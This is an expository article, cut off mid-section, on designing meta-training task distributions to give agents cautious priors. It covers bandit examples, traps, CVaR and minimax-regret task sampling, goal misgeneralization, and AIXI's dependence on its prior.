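# Engineering meta-training task distributions to instill cautious or pessimistic priors

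## Bayes-optimal agents and how training tasks become a prior

Meta-training trains an AI agent on many different tasks so that it learns how to adapt to a new one. A developer repeatedly draws tasks at random from a collection and trains a single agent with memory on them. When this works well, the agent behaves in a new task as if it had beliefs about which tasks it was likely to meet, and those beliefs match the proportions in the collection. A developer who wants a cautious agent could therefore fill the collection with many dangerous tasks, in which some tempting action leads to a large or permanent loss. The agent should then enter unfamiliar situations as though they might contain such actions. Whether this can work depends on how an agent's starting beliefs shape its behavior and how accurately training instills them.

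### Two slot machines

In this theory, an agent is anything that repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule that determines its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far.

Suppose an agent has 20 pulls to divide between two slot machines. Machine A pays one coin on half of its pulls, and the agent knows this. Machine B is either generous, paying a coin every time, or broken, never paying at all. The agent's prior is the probabilities it gives to these two worlds before seeing any evidence. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior by multiplying each world's prior probability by the probability of the evidence in that world, then rescaling so that the results add up to one. Here a single pull of B shows the agent which world it is in, but with noisier machines the posterior would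 change gradually.

A Bayes-optimal agent is one whose policy has the highest expected reward under its prior, counting the value of what it may learn on the way. Write $p$ for the prior probability that B is generous. Twenty pulls of A bring 10 coins on average. Trying B first brings 20 coins if B is generous. If B is broken, the attempt wastes one pull and leaves 19 pulls of A, worth 9.5 coins. So trying B is the better plan when

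$$20p + 9.5(1-p) > 10,$$

which means when $p$ is above 1/21, or about 5%. An agent with a prior of 10% will pull B, even though A is five times as likely to pay on that first pull. It gives up some expected reward now for information it can use 19 more times.

A second agent, with a prior of 2%, pulls A twenty times. A's rewards give no information about B, so the agent's posterior is still 2% at the end. If B was generous all along, the second agent has earned about half as much as the first. Both agents followed the best policy for their priors, but the second never collected the evidence that would have corrected its prior.

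Statisticians call this incomplete learning. *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) gives the general argument for a choice between a machine with a fixed reward and one with an unknown reward. If a decision rule depends only on the posterior, then once it picks the fixed machine it will pick it forever, because the posterior no longer changes. This creates a real chance of playing the worse machine forever. The effect is weaker when the agent has more pulls ahead. With $T$ pulls instead of 20, the threshold in the example becomes $1/(T+1)$, so an agent with many pulls left will try B even when B is very unlikely to be better. According to a survey, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), the classic proofs of incomplete learning, which go back to 1974, hold only for agents that discount the future, giving later rewards less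 weight.

The problem returns in richer worlds. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent whose prior covers every computable world. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of the actions it doesn't take, so it can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a similar theorem by Orseau. In some worlds, a Bayesian agent decides that its current strategy is good enough, stops exploring, and from then on falls short of the best possible value by one half, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, a Bayes-optimal agent does end up acting optimally if its prior covers only finite worlds in which every state stays reachable and it looks further and further ahead.

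So far, a bad prior could only make the agent miss some coins. Now suppose the broken version of B jams both machines at the first pull, so that neither ever pays again. This is a trap, meaning a state or action after which the lost reward can never be recovered. Trying B is now worth $20p$ coins, compared with 10 for staying with A, so the threshold for trying B rises from about 5% to 50%. It stays at 50% however many pulls remain, whereas without the trap it fell as the number of pulls grew.

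Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, rules out traps by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that without this assumption, an agent that explores enough to become optimal eventually in every computable world will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer reach its own destruction. (The proof requires that the true world does not offer near-maximal reward forever.) The thesis gives the simplest case, in which there are two possible worlds and two actions. In each world one action leads to full reward forever and the other to zero reward forever, and the worlds differ only in which action is which. The agent has no evidence before its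 first move, so unless somebody warns it, its choice depends only on its prior. Reluctance to explore, which looked like a defect in the slot-machine example, does much to keep an agent alive in a world with traps.

### How meta-training sets the prior

A traditional Bayesian designer writes the prior down as a formula. Meta-training produces one from examples. The standard account comes from Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, who describe a loop along these lines:

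1. Draw a task from the task distribution (the probabilities with which training tasks come up), and do not tell the agent which task it is.
2. Reset the agent's memory and let it act for a fixed number of steps. Its memory takes in each action and what followed.
3. Score the episode by its total reward.
4. After a batch of episodes, adjust the weights of the agent's neural network so that it chooses actions with a higher total reward more often.
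5. Repeat with fresh tasks until the scores stop improving.

In Ortega and colleagues' version, the network estimates the future reward of each action. The agent chooses at random at first and gradually commits to the actions with the highest estimates, which gives it time to learn about branches it would otherwise skip. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the agent adapts to a new task only through its memory.

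Why should this loop lead to Bayes-optimal behavior? Call the hidden task $\theta$ and its probability in the task distribution $P(\theta)$. Averaged over many episodes, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t \,\Big|\, \theta, \pi\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. This is already the quantity that a Bayes-optimal agent maximizes, with the task distribution in the place of the prior. The average over tasks could still hide a crude compromise, one fixed behavior that does passably everywhere. It does not, and the reason lies in what the agent can see. Consider all the training episodes in which the agent reaches some particular history $h$ of actions and observations. The probability that the trainer draws task $\theta$ and the agent then arrives at $h$ is

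$$P(\theta)\,\prod_k \pi(a_k \mid h_k)\, P(o_k \mid \theta, h_k, a_k),$$

where $h_k$ is the history before step $k$, and $a_k$ and $o_k$ are the action and observation at that step. The agent never sees $\theta$, so the factors with $\pi$ are the same for every task and drop out of any comparison between tasks. What remains is the prior times the probability of the observations, which is Bayes' rule. Among the episodes that pass through $h$, then, the tasks occur in the proportions of the posterior. An action that scores well after $h$ is one that does well on average over the posterior, and the policy with the highest score makes the best such choice after every history it can reach. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network. Ortega and colleagues put it that the training samples are implicitly filtered by it.

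In the slot-machine example, the trainer rewards networks that try B if B is generous in 10% of the tasks, but rewards networks that leave it alone if B is generous in only 2%. The choice of tasks can also shift a prediction by degree, as in coin tossing. If the trainer draws each coin's chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1, the best estimate of the chance that the next toss lands heads is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). After one toss that lands heads, this gives 2/3. If the trainer instead favors coins that rarely land heads, by drawing their chances from a Beta(1, 5) distribution, the best estimate after the same toss is 2/7.

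The derivation applies to the policy with the highest score. Ortega and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that training finds this policy. The network must be able to represent it, the network's memory must be large enough to hold what matters about the past, and the optimizer must find it. The derivation also assumes that the agent's task is in the training distribution. For histories that never occurred in training, the score does not constrain the agent, so its behavior depends on how the network generalizes.

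### Tests against exact solutions

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory directly, and their experiment is the historical basis for treating training tasks as a prior. They chose 14 small tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could compute exactly. In ten of them, the agent predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as a coin toss or a draw from a bell curve. The other four had two slot machines. In one, each machine's chance of paying was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In another, the first machine tended to be better, and to do well, an agent had to learn that bias in training. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The agents were LSTMs, an older type of neural network with a running memory, and the team trained ten per task from different random starting weights.

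The researchers compared the trained networks' behavior with that of Bayes-optimal agents over 500 test episodes. They measured how far the networks' probabilities were from the exact ones on the prediction tasks. For the slot machines, they compared the networks' rewards with those of an agent that used Gittins indices, which combine a machine's expected payout with the potential value of the information gained by playing it. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents.

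They also tested whether the two kinds of agent compute in the same way. They trained a translator to map the memory states of one agent onto those of the other, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. The Bayes-optimal agents could stand in for the networks very well, but the networks stood in for the Bayes-optimal agents less well, probably because the networks store more than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads require the same prediction but may leave a network in different states. Part of this evidence is weak, because on the slot machines even untrained networks' memory states translated fairly well.

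The third result is that the ten networks trained on each task differed early on but converged on the same Bayes-optimal behavior, which Mikulik and colleagues describe as a fixed point of meta-training. This agreement is good evidence for tasks of this size, but, as the team notes, it doesn't show what happens when the network cannot learn the best policy.

The tasks were also very simple, with two machines and 20 steps. No pull could spoil later ones, so there were no traps, and the experiment could not show whether a network picks up a prior about danger.

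Later work has mostly confirmed this picture for prediction. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) treats it as established for both LSTMs and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) measured how much a prior improves a transformer's predictions. They trained one transformer on coins whose chance of heads was always 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins of every kind. On test coins of the first kind, the first transformer's total prediction error over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower, close to the 2.290 bits given by exact Bayesian calculation. Another of their tests is better evidence on whether a prior will persist. They gave a transformer sequences that broke a regularity present in all its training data. A Bayesian predictor with the training prior can never fully recover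 from this, because its prior rules out the truth. After 1,024 symbols it was still losing 2.299 bits per symbol, and the transformer, which had acquired the same limitation, was losing 2.309. When the structure of the data was hidden, though, small transformers missed most of it, and only larger ones with more training came close to the Bayesian result.

The evidence is more mixed for agents that act. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on harder tasks. In one, the Tiger problem, an agent chooses between a door hiding a treasure (a reward of 10) and a door hiding a tiger (a penalty of 100). It can first listen for a noisy hint, with a penalty of 1. Ordinary meta-training came close to Bayes-optimal on the easier versions but fell short on the hardest, where the tiger moves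 about and the hints are poor. It also failed on a task with ten machines and an "oracle" that gives little reward but reveals the best machine. The agent learned to consult the oracle but did not use the answer consistently. An agent that also learned to predict its next observation and reward solved both tasks after training on the same task distribution. The distribution was therefore adequate, but ordinary meta-training did not teach the agent everything in it. The failures are a little worrying because they came where an agent has to give up some reward for information before it commits itself, which is a large part of being cautious.

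### Choosing caution by choosing tasks

If the training tasks determine the prior, and the prior determines what an agent is willing to try, then designers can choose an agent's caution by choosing its tasks. Ortega and colleagues came close to proposing this in 2019. They wrote that an agent trained on an imperfect simulator should explore the real world cautiously, and they suggested that trainers could make agents risk-sensitive by changing the statistics of the tasks. They also admitted that they knew of no adequate formal language for describing which property of a set of tasks produces which ability in the agent.

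The proposal requires that a suitable prior exists, under which the best policy avoids real traps and still gets useful work done, and that training transmits this prior to the network. Theory gives some support for the first requirement. Leike and Hutter proved that a "dogmatic" prior can hold a Bayesian agent to almost any policy that keeps earning some reward, though following a fixed policy is narrower than judging danger well. The second requirement was easier to meet with the coins and slot machines because every kind of outcome came up constantly. Disasters are rare, and the actions that avert them often are too. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found that reinforcement learning can miss the right action altogether when the model seldom tries it at the outset because its earlier training data seldom showed it.

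## How the mix of training tasks sets the level of caution

A designer who wants to set an agent's caution through its training tasks has to decide how many of them should be dangerous and how bad the danger should be. As a simple example, suppose every training task contains a button that the agent has never seen before. Pressing it gains $g$ coins in a safe task and loses $L$ coins in a dangerous one, while not pressing it gives 0. A fraction $p$ of the tasks are dangerous, and the agent can press only once.

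On average, pressing brings $(1-p)g - pL$ coins, so a Bayes-optimal agent presses only if

$$p < \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

With $g=1$ and $L=99$, the threshold is 1%. The highest-scoring policy presses every button if fewer than 1% of training tasks are dangerous, and presses none if more than 1% are.

The same rule is easier to use when written in odds, the ratio of dangerous tasks to safe ones. The agent presses if $p/(1-p)$ is below $g/L$, so doubling the odds of danger has the same effect as doubling the loss. A designer who can build only a few dangerous tasks can therefore increase the loss in each one. If one task in 1,000 is dangerous, any loss above 999 coins stops the agent from pressing. If one in ten is dangerous, any loss above 9 coins is enough. Changing the odds and changing the loss are equivalent only for the ideal policy, though. A huge loss that occurs once in 1,000 tasks gives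 a network a very noisy training signal.

Training can also accidentally hide how severe a loss is. Trainers often clip rewards, limiting each one to a range such as −1 to 1, because very large rewards make training unstable. Clipping turns the loss of 99 coins into a loss of 1, which raises the share of dangerous tasks at which the agent stops pressing buttons from 1% to 50%. An agent trained with 10% dangerous tasks would then press every button, although it should have stopped at 1%. Checking only the list of tasks would not reveal the problem. Dividing all rewards by the same number avoids it because the ratio of loss to gain stays the same.

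### A warning sign

An agent that refuses every unfamiliar button is safe and not much use. To do better it needs evidence, so suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of dangerous tasks and in 10% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing the sign multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8/0.1, which is 8. Seeing no sign multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or 2/9. The agent still presses when the resulting odds are below 1/99, so there are now two thresholds:

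$$8\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{1}{99} \;\Rightarrow\; p < \frac{1}{793} \approx 0.13\%, \qquad \frac{2}{9}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{1}{99} \;\Rightarrow\; p < \frac{1}{23} \approx 4.3\%.$$

If dangerous tasks make up less than 0.13% of training, the agent presses the button even when it sees the warning sign. Between 0.13% and 4.3%, it presses only when there is no sign. Above 4.3%, it never presses, because even a button without a sign is too likely to be dangerous.

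How many coins the agent loses through a mistake depends on the world it ends up in. The table gives each policy's average number of coins per task for three possible shares of dangerous tasks in that world.

| Policy | 0.1% dangerous | 1% dangerous | 5% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press | 0.90 | 0.00 | −4.00 |
| Press unless the sign appears | 0.88 | 0.69 | −0.14 |
| Never press | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

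Suppose the true share of dangerous tasks is 1%. A designer who trains with 5% gets an overcautious agent that never presses, and it gives up 0.69 coins per task compared with an agent that heeds the sign. Training with 0.1% loses just as much on average if the true share is 1%, and far more if it turns out to be 5%. Refusing never loses more than one coin, while pressing can lose 99, so a designer who is unsure of the true share has reason to include too many dangerous tasks rather than too few. But the training share has to stay inside the range where the agent heeds the sign. The middle of that range on the odds scale is 1 to 132, or $p \approx 0.75\%$.

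The range is wider when the sign distinguishes dangerous tasks from safe ones more reliably. Here, the odds at the upper limit are 36 times those at the lower limit. If the sign appeared in 99% of dangerous tasks and 1% of safe ones, the agent would heed it for any share of dangerous tasks between 0.01% and 50%, so the designer could easily choose a share that works. If an agent is meant to be both careful and useful, putting better evidence of danger into the tasks may therefore help more than adjusting the number of dangerous tasks.

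This again assumes that training finds the best policy for the mix. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training language models as long-running agents, analyzes a problem with two contexts and two actions, much like the sign and the button. It models the agent as having one part that responds to the context and a bias that favors the same action in every context. The paper proves that REINFORCE, a basic training method that makes rewarded actions more likely, leads to a policy that responds to the context if the mix of training tasks is balanced enough. With an unbalanced mix, the agent learns to prefer one action whatever the context and generalizes poorly.

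This is a problem for the button, because pressing is the right answer in 99% of tasks when 1% are dangerous, so the agent may learn to press every time. Since frequency can be traded against severity, one remedy is to make half of the tasks dangerous and reduce the loss to 1 coin. The odds of danger times the loss stay the same, so the best policy is still to heed the sign, but now pressing and not pressing are each often the right answer. Clipping would do no damage either. However, the agent would have learned the right behavior from wrong beliefs about the world, which could matter if it later met a button with different stakes.

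### Longer tasks

The thresholds also depend on how long a task lasts. Let the agent press the button up to 100 times. A safe button now brings 100 coins. A dangerous one still does its harm only once, since the agent loses 99 coins on the first press, learns what the button does and stops. Without a sign, the threshold becomes

$$p < \frac{100}{100+99} \approx 50\%.$$

If the sign is back and appears once at the start, the agent heeds it when about 11–82% of tasks are dangerous, up from 0.13–4.3%. With 5% dangerous tasks, the agent used to refuse every button, but now it presses them all, with or without the sign, although the mix of tasks is the same. Long tasks make experiments more valuable, as they did with the slot machines, so they weaken caution unless the loss grows too. A loss of 9,900 coins would bring the threshold back to 1%. The loss from a trap grows automatically with the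 length of the task.

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained agents on a task similar to the button example. One option always gave a reward of 0. The other gave noisy rewards whose average varied from task to task, with a mean of −1 across all tasks. Trying it was therefore worthwhile only if the agent could identify a good task early enough to benefit. The researchers varied how much the tasks differed, how noisy the rewards were and how many choices an episode contained. For each combination, they calculated how many times an ideal agent should try the unknown option before settling on one of the two.

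They found a sharp boundary between settings where the ideal agent explores and settings where it never tries the unknown option, even though it would gain from doing so in some tasks. Longer episodes widened the range of settings where exploring is worthwhile. LSTM networks trained on the same settings reproduced the boundary, including how it shifted with episode length. Meta-training can therefore instill a reluctance to try things as well as a way of learning from them, at least when the unknown option is merely poor rather than disastrous.

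Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights on one setting close to the boundary, where exploring was slightly better. Some of the networks explored and learned, while others never tried the unknown option. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike. Near a threshold, the caution of a trained agent can therefore depend on chance, and testing one agent is a poor guide to the next one trained on the same tasks. This is another reason to choose a mix well inside the range where the agent heeds the sign.

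The same researchers also tried a small maze with three kinds of reward. The smallest was always in the same place, a medium one was in one of 5 places, and the largest was in one of 11. Agents trained on short episodes walked back and forth to the small reward. With longer episodes, agents learned to search for the medium reward and then for the large one. When tested on episodes longer or shorter than those in training, agents collected less reward, and the drop grew with the difference in length. An agent's caution therefore fits the length of its training tasks and may be wrong for a deployment that lasts much longer. Lange and Sprekeler point out that this creates a dilemma for robots, because training for quick adaptation should protect the hardware but also pushes agents toward fixed habits and too little exploration.

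### Giving more weight to the worst tasks

Instead of adding dangerous tasks, a trainer can keep the mix as it is and change how the tasks count. The usual tool is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which comes from finance. It is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. With $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks toward 0 it approaches the single worst outcome. (Some papers count from the other end. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), a level of 0.9 means the hardest 10% of tasks.)

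CVaR has a second definition, known as the dual form, which connects it to priors. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, state it for outcomes in general. For tasks $\theta$ with probabilities $P(\theta)$ and values $V(\theta)$, it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{w}\; \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,w(\theta)\,V(\theta), \qquad 0 \le w(\theta) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,w(\theta) = 1.$$

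An agent trained to maximize CVaR over tasks acts as if an imaginary adversary had made bad tasks more probable, multiplying the probability of any task by at most $1/\alpha$. If 2% of tasks are dangerous and $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can raise their share to 20%. This is equivalent to having an ordinary prior that is more pessimistic than the task distribution.

For the button without a sign, $\alpha = 0.1$ lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.1%. With the sign, the range in which the agent heeds it drops to about 0.013–0.43%. It is easy to make the agent too cautious this way. In a mix with 1% dangerous tasks, ordinary training produces an agent that heeds the sign, but at $\alpha = 0.1$ the dangerous tasks count as 10% and the agent refuses every button. The trainer would need an $\alpha$ above 0.23 to keep the agent useful.

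These figures come from averaging over luck within each task and then picking out the worst tasks. Rigter and colleagues instead apply CVaR to the total reward, which also depends on luck. They prove that the result equals the average reward when an adversary can change both the prior and the probabilities of events within each task, with a single limit of $1/\alpha$ on the two changes combined. An agent optimizing this objective guards against the sign failing to appear as well as against being in a dangerous task. It would heed the sign only if $\alpha$ were above about 0.31.

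Rigter and colleagues measured how much performance this caution sacrifices. In a betting game, an agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It does not know its chance of winning, but the average chance under its prior is 10/11. In a driving task, it chooses between types of road with unknown travel times. They gave the agents these priors directly and let them plan by searching through possible futures, so the results show what behavior the objective favors but do not test meta-training. Each figure comes from 2,000 episodes.

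| What the agent maximized | Betting: average | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: worst 3% | Driving: average | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$ | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 |
| CVaR with $\alpha = 0.03$ | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 29.6 | 25.4 | 23.5 |

With $\alpha = 0.03$, the gambler practically stops betting and keeps its starting 10 units, even though the game is strongly tilted in its favor. The first bet loses about 9% of the time, so the worst 3% of outcomes are all losses even for one small bet. The driver benefits more from caution. It gives up about two fifths of its average reward, but its worst 3% of trips improve from 5.6 to 23.5 because it can take a slower, more predictable road. Caution gives up less reward when a task has a decent safe alternative,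 and designers can build such alternatives into their tasks.

In *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023), Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues applied CVaR to meta-training. The simplest method runs a batch of tasks and trains only on the fraction $\alpha$ with the lowest rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, trainers often use a critic, a learned estimate of future reward that makes training less noisy. Training only on the worst episodes can then push the agent in the wrong direction, because every change in the policy changes how likely those episodes are. Greenberg and colleagues proved that this problem disappears when the trainer selects tasks instead of episodes, because the agent can't change how often the trainer draws each task.

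The simple method still wastes most of its data. The team's second algorithm, RoML, learns which tasks currently give low rewards and draws them more often, so that every episode contributes to training. It can be added to an existing meta-training method and changes only how tasks are chosen.

One of their tests is a lot like the button. An agent has to reach a target quickly, and the short route crosses a bridge over an abyss. Rain makes the bridge slippery, and the agent isn't told the amount of rain, which varies from task to task. It gets four attempts of 32 steps in each task. Ordinary meta-training produced agents that tried the bridge and occasionally fell off. With $\alpha = 0.01$, both CVaR methods produced agents that took the long way round and did better in the worst 1% of tasks. RoML's average reward stayed competitive with the ordinary agents'. This is fairly direct evidence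 that a trainer can make an agent more cautious by changing only which tasks it practices on, though an agent that fell lost only one of its four attempts and suffered no permanent harm.

The other main tests used simulated robots that had to run or walk with different body weights, speeds or shapes. Greenberg and colleagues ran 18 comparisons with $\alpha = 0.05$, each with 30 training runs and 1,000 test tasks. RoML improved the average over the worst 5% of tasks in all 18, and the average over all tasks in 5. For a running cheetah whose weight varied, the worst-5% score rose from 1,072 to 1,259. For an ant with a varying body, it rose from 1,365 to 1,368, a gain smaller than the spread between runs. The simple method failed on every version of the cheetah, scoring 38 where ordinary meta-training scored 1,072, perhaps because each update used so few tasks.

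These robots did not become cautious in the everyday sense. The humanoid, for example, learned to lean forward so that gravity would help it carry a heavier body. Practice on hard tasks teaches an agent whatever works best in them, which was staying away in the bridge task and a better way of walking in the heavy-body task. A designer who wants caution has to make sure that holding back is the best response in the worst tasks.

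Later work has mostly focused on finding the hard tasks with less computation. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) treats the preference for difficult tasks as a way of minimizing tail risk, and the tail as a shifted version of the original task distribution. *Fast and Robust* (2025) assumes that a task that is hard now will still be relatively hard after a small change to the network, which lets a trainer predict difficulty without running every task.

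None of these methods can add a danger that the original distribution lacks, because multiplying a probability of zero by $1/\alpha$ still gives zero. RoML is also limited to a family of distributions that the designer picks beforehand. If every distribution in that family has a single peak, RoML can concentrate on only one cluster of hard tasks. When the tasks include two unrelated kinds of disaster, the agent might therefore get extra practice on only one of them.

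### The least favorable prior

CVaR starts from a task distribution that the designer trusts to some extent. A designer with no idea how common danger will be could instead prepare for the worst mix of tasks. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a game in which an opponent, "nature", chooses the prior while the agent chooses a policy, and neither sees the other's choice. The least favorable prior is the one for which the agent's best response performs worst.

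Much depends on how "worst" is defined. If nature picks tasks to minimize the agent's reward, it can choose worlds where every reward is zero, and the agent learns nothing. A related problem arises with the button. An agent that presses with probability $x$ expects to lose $99x$ coins in a dangerous task, so it can protect its worst-case reward only by never pressing, even if the button is safe in all but one of a million tasks. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in robust training generally, where policies trained for the worst case act very conservatively and do worse on average.

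Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore use regret, the difference between what the agent earns and what the best policy for that particular world would have earned. Refusing a safe button now counts as a mistake. If the agent presses with probability $x$, its expected regret is $1-x$ in a safe task and $99x$ in a dangerous one. Raising $x$ reduces one and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

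$$1 - x = 99x \;\Rightarrow\; x = 1\%.$$

The agent that minimizes its worst-case regret presses 1% of the time. The least favorable prior also puts 1% on danger, which is the threshold from the start of the example. This prior is the mix that makes the agent's decision hardest. A world full of dangerous buttons would make the decision easy, because the agent could refuse to press.

Training on the least favorable prior alone does not guarantee a cautious agent. When 1% of tasks are dangerous, always pressing, never pressing and every policy in between have the same average reward. Ordinary meta-training could therefore produce any of them, including an agent that always presses and has a regret of 99 in every dangerous task. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that, in general, a best response to the least favorable prior need not minimize worst-case regret. When there are finitely many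 policies to choose from, the policy that does minimize it has to be a mixture of at least two best responses. To find that mixture, a trainer has to keep adjusting the tasks during training. One of their algorithms alternates between small steps that change the policy to reduce regret and small steps that change the prior to increase it.

They tested the idea on small problems. With two slot machines, the least favorable prior made the machines as hard to tell apart as possible before the first pull. On five sets of 16 random worlds, the policy that minimized worst-case regret did much better in its worst case than the best policy for a uniform prior, which gives every world the same probability. In larger families of worlds with five states and two actions, an approximate version was also the most robust of the policies they compared, though the method has no guarantee in that setting.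 These results suggest that a uniform prior is not an especially safe choice, even if it looks neutral to a designer who knows nothing.

However, an agent that minimizes worst-case regret is still almost useless when possible losses are much larger than possible gains and the evidence is imperfect. Never pressing has a worst-case regret of 1, and pressing 1% of the time reduces it only to 0.99. With the warning sign, the agent can reduce it to 0.957 at best, by pressing about 4.8% of the time when there is no sign and never when there is one. In a world where 1% of tasks are dangerous, that agent would earn about 0.03 coins per task, while an agent that always pressed when there was no sign and never pressed when there was one would earn 0.69.

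### When the danger is visible

Minimizing regret works much better if the agent can see which kind of task it is in. It can then reach zero regret, but only by pressing the safe buttons and leaving the dangerous ones alone. Maximizing worst-case reward gives the agent no reason to distinguish between them, because the worst case is 0 whether it does so or never presses any button.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because it nearly always coincides with the right one in training. In the main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. "Always press" is the same type of wrong goal when almost all training buttons are safe.

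Their first theorem shows that ordinary training cannot rule out the wrong goal if the tasks that separate the two goals are rare enough. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible score. If the share of separating tasks is no larger than this shortfall, with total reward scaled from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still pass as nearly optimal. With a visible dangerous button, an agent that always presses loses an average of $99p$ coins per task, where $p$ is the share of dangerous tasks. If one task in 10,000 is dangerous, the loss is about a hundredth of a coin per task, which training could easily fail to correct.

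By the second theorem, an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum will also be close to optimal on every mix of the same tasks, including mixes of only the rare ones. This assumes that the agent sees the whole task. If something important is hidden, the unavoidable regret is added, which for the button would be 0.957 or 0.99 out of a possible gain of 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of separating tasks from 0.001% to 10% in three kinds of maze. Agents trained in the ordinary way, on a fixed distribution, learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two kinds of maze and about 1% in the third. The researchers compared this with methods that estimate the agent's regret on each maze and train on the mazes with the highest estimates. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, all of these methods produced the right behavior at 1%. The most advanced method also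 made random edits to the mazes, and when the researchers gave it the true best score for each maze, it worked in all three kinds at every share above zero. So a trainer may not need to know in advance which tasks are important, provided a few of them turn up and the regret estimates are good.

Without the true best scores, the regret estimates were sometimes poor. The practical methods used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a maze in place of the highest possible reward. In a maze with keys and chests, where a high score rarely happens by luck, the estimates were so far off that the most advanced method did worse than ordinary training. The same flaw would hide excess caution from the trainer. An agent that never presses a safe button never learns that pressing it earns a reward, so its highest recorded reward is 0 and its estimated regret is also 0. The mazes also contained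 no catastrophes, and a mouse that went to the wrong place only missed its reward.

### Choosing the distribution on purpose

Most research on agents that learn within a task takes the training distribution as given. Kleine Buening and colleagues noted in 2023 that earlier work on meta-trained Bayesian agents had optimized for a fixed distribution without studying the distribution's effects. Zighem and Vie (2026) argue in *Position* that no work on in-context reinforcement learning, where an agent adapts to a new task with its weights fixed, treats the design of the prior as a main objective. Researchers train on hand-picked families of tasks, such as sets of slot machines, platform games or robot benchmarks, and do not ask which distribution over environments would be best.

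Zighem and Vie wrote a generator for small artificial worlds, with between two and a few dozen states and two to four actions. It varies how the states connect, how unpredictable the actions' effects are and where rewards and penalties occur. A network trained only on these worlds could solve standard test problems that it had not seen. One of them was FrozenLake, a slippery grid with holes that end the attempt. The network typically needed 27 episodes to solve it, compared with 46 for UCB-VI, a strong conventional algorithm, and 1,014 for basic Q-learning. A generator like this would let designers directly set the share of traps, the size of the losses and the quality of the warning signs.

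Zighem and Vie's training method also shows that the task distribution alone does not determine an agent's caution. The network learns to imitate the best policy for each sampled world, so when it cannot tell which world it is in, it averages over those policies. They acknowledge that the best way to explore may be quite different from this average. In the button example, the best policy presses in every safe task and declines in every dangerous one, so with 5% dangerous tasks the imitator would press about 95% of the time, almost regardless of whether the loss was 99 coins or 99 million. An agent trained on reward with the same tasks would not press at all.

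## Dogmatic priors that hold an agent to a chosen policy

Enough dangerous training tasks can make an agent refuse to press an unfamiliar button, but a prior can control much more than one choice. The dogmatic prior gives high probability to worlds that permanently punish any departure from a chosen policy, so an agent never departs from that policy while it expects to keep earning some reward by following it. Leike and Hutter presented this as a defect in the theory of ideal agents, but a designer who wants a restrained agent might find it useful.

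### AIXI's dependence on its prior

The agent in the proof is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its overall prediction is a weighted mixture of the predictions in all computable worlds:

$$\xi = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is a world and $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A world whose program is one bit longer gets half the weight. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for this mixture. No computer can run it, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Its use is in showing what follows from Bayesian reasoning alone, without the errors of any particular algorithm.

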